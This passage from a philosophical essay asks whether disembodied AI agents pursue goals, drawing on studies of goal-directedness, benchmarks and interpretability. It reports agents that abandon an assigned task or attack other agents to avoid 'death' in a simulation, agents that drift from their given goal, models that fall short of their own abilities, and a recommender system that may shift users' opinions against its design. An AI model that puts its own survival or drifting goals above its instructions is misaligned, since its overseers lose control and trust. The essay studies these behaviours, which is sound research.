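The argument depends heavily on its definitions. Ma and Narayanan define an agent as something that senses and acts in a continuous loop, and they specify that it needs no body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Computers are physical too, but Ma and Narayanan discount this because the same computation could run on other hardware. A robot's control program could also run on other hardware, so the difference between a robot and a disembodied agent must lie in the robot's sensors and motors.

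The most important part of Ma and Narayanan's argument is their definition of motivation, under which a system has a goal if it ranks states and moves towards the better ones. They say that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal", and that some equally hard digital task could take its place. Defenders of the argument for a body would reply that no other task could replace survival, because survival is the reason that anything is better or worse *for* the system. Ma and Narayanan explicitly allow that an algorithm which cares about nothing could be intelligent. They therefore make a good case that a system can pursue outcomes without a body, but they do little to refute the first premise of the opposing argument.

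Their example may count more strongly against the third premise. They assume that computing power and energy cost the agent practically nothing. Suppose instead that it has $100 and must pay $20 a day for its server. Unless it earns more, it will stop running after five days. Money now matters to it in something like the way sugar matters to a bacterium, and the threat isn't merely simulated. Barandiaran and colleagues could object that the agent doesn't produce its own parts and that the server's owner could always waive the bill. Still, the agent has to keep itself going, and it is hard to see what arms or legs would add.

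Some researchers define embodiment in a way that software could satisfy without a physical body. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), list properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious according to scientific theories. One is agency, which they describe as learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals. Another is embodiment, which they define as modelling how the system's outputs affect its inputs and using that model in perception or control. This is close to what O'Regan and Noë call mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. An animal in a computer simulation could be embodied in this sense and in Chen and Chen's, but not in Ma and Narayanan's.

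Embodiment of this kind can help a system pursue a goal. A robot that can't tell whether a cup moved or its camera did will waste time correcting errors that don't exist. But a thermostat corrects departures from its set temperature without any model of its own effects, so on the simplest account of goals, a system can have one without even this much embodiment.

### Whose goals are they?

Another common objection is that artificial goals belong to the designers. The owner chose 20 °C, and a programmer wrote the party into the Smallville agent's description. This objection seems right for guns and clocks, which contribute nothing to choosing or pursuing a target, but it is less convincing for a torpedo that steers itself.

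A goal's origin doesn't settle whose goal it is. People get many of their goals from evolution, their parents or their employers. A nurse who adopts her hospital's hygiene standards has made them her own, even though somebody else wrote them. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this for social norms. They say the individual internalizes the norm, acts on it, and succeeds or fails, and that the outcome affects the individual in some way.

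A system can also pursue something its designers didn't want, which suggests that not all its goals are theirs. Kenton and colleagues discuss systems that recommend content online. Researchers have worried that a system rewarded for clicks will push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. One proposed solution is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't increase the reward. But developers usually build such models from records of how users behaved after seeing earlier recommendations. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the system's recommendations. By the test of adaptation, the system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which the design was supposed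 to prevent.

The remaining requirement is that success or failure affect the individual. If nobody comes to the Smallville agent's party, this goes into its memory and may change its later plans. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably say that this is the wrong kind of effect, but their own example is a change in someone's socially constructed identity, such as a nurse losing her reputation for being careful. An agent with a lasting record could also lose its reputation with the other residents. It may well be true that the nurse would mind and the agent wouldn't, but minding is a matter of feeling, which isn't among the three conditions.

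## Do AI agents without bodies pursue goals?

A language model by itself takes in a text, produces a continuation and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers write a program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of possible actions. The model writes some reasoning and names an action. The program carries out that action in a software environment, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the program stops the loop.

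*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) used such a loop to have models build towers from simulated blocks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build the tallest tower it could from two of four blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. Its first readings were 9.68 cm for block a, 7.92 for b, 8.15 for c and 10.43 for d. Since a and d looked tallest, it measured each of them three more times and didn't remeasure the others. Then it put d on a, which made the tallest possible tower.

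This loop has no camera or motor, but it is closed in the same way as a robot's, because what the model does determines what it receives next. The agent could go back and check a doubtful reading, for example. It therefore has the feedback that Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of purpose requires. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. When they did, they were not using feedback from anything outside themselves.

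### Measuring a goal from behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's view that a system has a goal if assuming it has that goal helps us predict what it does. Its measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much the assumption helps.

Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right. Cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse sees which side it is on. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how strongly this suggests that the mouse is after the cheese, a researcher first writes the suspected goal as a utility, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

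The next step is to predict what a mouse with that goal would do. A perfectly competent mouse would get the cheese every time, but a clumsy one can have the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole range of predictions, in which the probability of an action is

p(action) = e^(β × utility of that action) / (sum of e^(β × utility) over all the actions)

The number β sets how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β increases, it picks the better action more often. Each prediction is the most random (highest-entropy) behaviour that would earn a given average utility, so the predictions assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

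The researcher then picks the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is 0.69, because e^0.69 is about 2 and e^−0.69 is about 0.5, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The last step is to compare this prediction with a random guess. For a single decision with n possible actions,

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over what the mouse actually does. For this mouse,

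(0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The contributions of multiple decisions add up, so a longer task allows a higher score.

The score is best understood as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is not accidental. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, a perfectly behaved agent scored lower, because more ways of behaving now led to success. Oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese every time also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, although they describe a version that would give such a mouse a negative score.

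A thermostat that always switches the heating the right way would also score 0.69, if the utility is +1 for moving the room towards the set temperature and −1 for moving it away. MacDermott and colleagues use a weaker standard than Dennett, because they compare the goal only with random choice, not with a description of the mechanism. Their formula can show that a system's behaviour fits a goal, but not that we need the goal to explain the behaviour.

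Another problem with using the measure on a language model is that the score depends on which outcome the researcher tests. Any system that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so testing whether a language model aims at the text it writes would tell us little. The researcher has to choose some effect of the text, such as a finished tower. A low score may then mean only that the agent was pursuing a different outcome.

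### Unable or not trying

An agent that builds a poor tower may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be good at measuring them and not have bothered. MEG would be low in both cases. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by comparing an agent with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. An agent could average 16.6 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, but it averages only 16.2 cm. Its score is the 1.2 cm it gains over random picking divided by the 1.6 cm it could gain, which is 0.75. A less able agent that could average at most 16.2 cm would score 1 for equally tall towers.

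To estimate how well a model could perform given its abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For example, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated which towers an agent with those errors would choose. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks. The first task was the two-block tower. In the second, the model knew all the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, which required reasoning but no measuring. In the third, the model also had to build the two towers, while the program replaced its action with a random one 20% of the time and added a Wikipedia passage to the program's own reply 20% of the time. The fourth task combined all of this and also required the model to measure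 the heights.

Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models usually fell short because they measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers.

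A lack of ability doesn't seem to explain these failures. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers on request, yet they did no better than other models when building was part of a larger task. The length of the larger tasks doesn't fully explain the failures either. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organize the same steps themselves. The models may have been bad at organizing, although the logs show that they almost always recognized that they had to measure before building.

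Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it didn't reach its full ability. In another test, the models had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed when it reached a certain height, after which they could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild. This test is close to the ordinary idea of goal-directed behaviour because the agent has to recover from a setback.

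A low score is harder to interpret. The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops after one reading may be doing well at a different objective. Describing it as "not trying" may be misleading, because that suggests the model had the goal and lacked the will.

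The eight models are now old, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a later test, in which researchers changed an agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, and with goals that required it to reach other goals first. However, it was sensitive to the task's difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The sensitivity to cues is stronger evidence against goal-directedness, because an agent pursuing the real goal shouldn't be affected by something that merely looks like one.

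### Games that don't explain themselves

The instructions state the goal in all the tower tasks, but not in ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, an agent receives at each step a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. Nothing in the game explains the rules or identifies the objects. The agent has to find out what its actions do, and what counts as finishing a level, by acting and watching what changes.

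The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline. At launch, the best verified score was 0.51%, and by July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

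The two setups differ in what the agent can remember. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the standard setup discards the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Barandiaran and Almendros compared language models to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, and a model in the standard setup is much like him. GPT-6 Astra has the same weights in both setups, but it pursues the aim of a game far more successfully with a continuous memory. So if anything here has a goal, it is probably the running agent, including its memory, and not the network alone.

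On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the typical person who completed the level, when run on the adapted setup at its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize studied how it played when it could write and run code. In one maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

These games come close to applying Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation directly, because the actions have new effects in every game. An agent with frozen weights can still adapt if it writes down what it learns. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that does this, with no weight updates from the test games. It tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records in its files which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it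 has ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics processor.

This doesn't show that these agents choose their own goals. The designers gave each game a fixed way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A model that has learned from a lot of writing about games can guess that a level has an end and look for it. Working out what the designers count as success is harder than following an instruction, but the designers still set the goal.

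### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on less tidy problems. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real freelance projects in fields such as software, architecture and video animation. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's.

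When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for its newer model, released in November. Part of the increase may come from the software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety also used stronger software in its July tests.

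To finish a project like this, an agent has to keep following a client's brief through a long series of smaller jobs. Knowing what the client wanted is a better way to predict whether the agent will shorten an animation that runs over time than studying the model's weights, which is the kind of usefulness Dennett had in mind. The index is less informative about projects that fail, because it provides only the final verdict, while Everitt and colleagues' formula requires a separate measurement of each ability a project calls for. An agent that delivers a bad floor plan may be unable to draw a good one, or it may have skipped the checking, like the models that measured each block only once.

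### Looking ahead to a rhyme

Success over many steps doesn't show that a model represents the outcome in advance. A language model produces one token at a time, so it might get through each step without representing later ones. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tested this on a small scale by examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Activity associated with "rabbit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

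The edits matter more than detecting the word early, because they changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The model therefore seems to have been writing towards a particular ending. This is a target in a modest sense, an inner state that represents something that doesn't exist yet and shapes the steps towards it. But the target is only a few words away. An agent that works for hours has to keep much of its plan in its notes and in the growing text, and find it there again at every step.

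### Losing track of a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied how well agents keep to a goal over such a long stretch of text. They gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal, either under that pressure or after pursuing another goal as a means to it. For example, an agent told to reduce a company's emissions may first need to make money. If it keeps pursuing profit when it already has plenty of money, it has drifted.

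All the agents drifted from their goals to some extent, and they drifted more when the task was long and required them to adapt, or when someone tried to divert them from their goals. The models differed greatly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that builds on the same code, argues that pressure from the context can undermine agents' goals.

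The likely cause of this drift is pattern-matching. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to it as the text gets longer. After fifty profitable trades, an agent's text contains fifty examples of profit-seeking and only one statement of its real goal, far back at the beginning. A system that predicts text might well continue the series. If so, the apparent pursuit of profit at trade 51 is partly imitation of trades 1 to 50.

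This counts against the idea that an agent's goal is a fixed part of it, like a thermostat's set temperature. The agent may still have had the goal, because people also slip into habits that defeat their purposes. Its trading even somewhat resembles the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and colleagues accept as a source of norms, since each trade makes another of the same kind more likely. They would presumably answer that nothing needs this habit in order to exist, and that a developer could end it by deleting the text.

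### Agents that run out of energy

None of these tests makes an agent's existence depend on its performance. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation that does, in which language-model agents live on a grid with scattered sources of energy. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step to stay in place or 2 to move, and needs 150 to reproduce. The program removes any agent whose energy reaches zero. Each agent sees a small area around it and can send messages to others nearby. It receives a description of its surroundings and possible actions, but no instruction to survive.

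In an experiment by Masumori and Ikegami, agents shared energy and reproduced when it was plentiful. When it was extremely scarce, agents running on some of the strongest models attacked others in more than 80% of cases. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. All of them obeyed when the path was safe, but only 33% did when it led through a deadly zone. The researchers conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models habits that favour survival.

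By the three accounts that don't involve self-maintenance, this is reasonable evidence of a goal that nobody wrote into the instructions. The agents gave up an assigned task to stay alive, and their behaviour changed with the supply of energy. But the wording of the descriptions could explain much of this behaviour. People have written a great deal about creatures that avoid death, and an agent told that it will die at zero energy may act as such creatures do in stories and games. Researchers could check this by keeping the rules and changing the labels, so that an agent with no "tokens" left merely becomes "inactive". If the agents then stopped avoiding zero, the word "die" was the main reason they had avoided it before.

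An enactivist could add that the agents' behaviour came from text written by people who had something to lose. They could also make the same objection as in DECIDE-SIM, that a rule in the program imposes the agents' death.

Someone who defines goals by self-maintenance can accept every result described here. The definition concerns how a system stays in existence, not how well it performs, so neither the 0.51% nor the 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for or against it. GPT-6.2 Astra would have been just as likely to keep running if it had lost every game. An agent that had to earn the money for its own server would be a more relevant case, even if it earned very little.

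Because the definition is compatible with any performance, it doesn't help predict how an agent will perform. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent will rebuild a fallen tower or abandon its instructions after a few hundred trades will find the other accounts more useful. The definition is meant to explain why running out of energy is bad *for* a bacterium, and test scores can't show whether that explanation is right.
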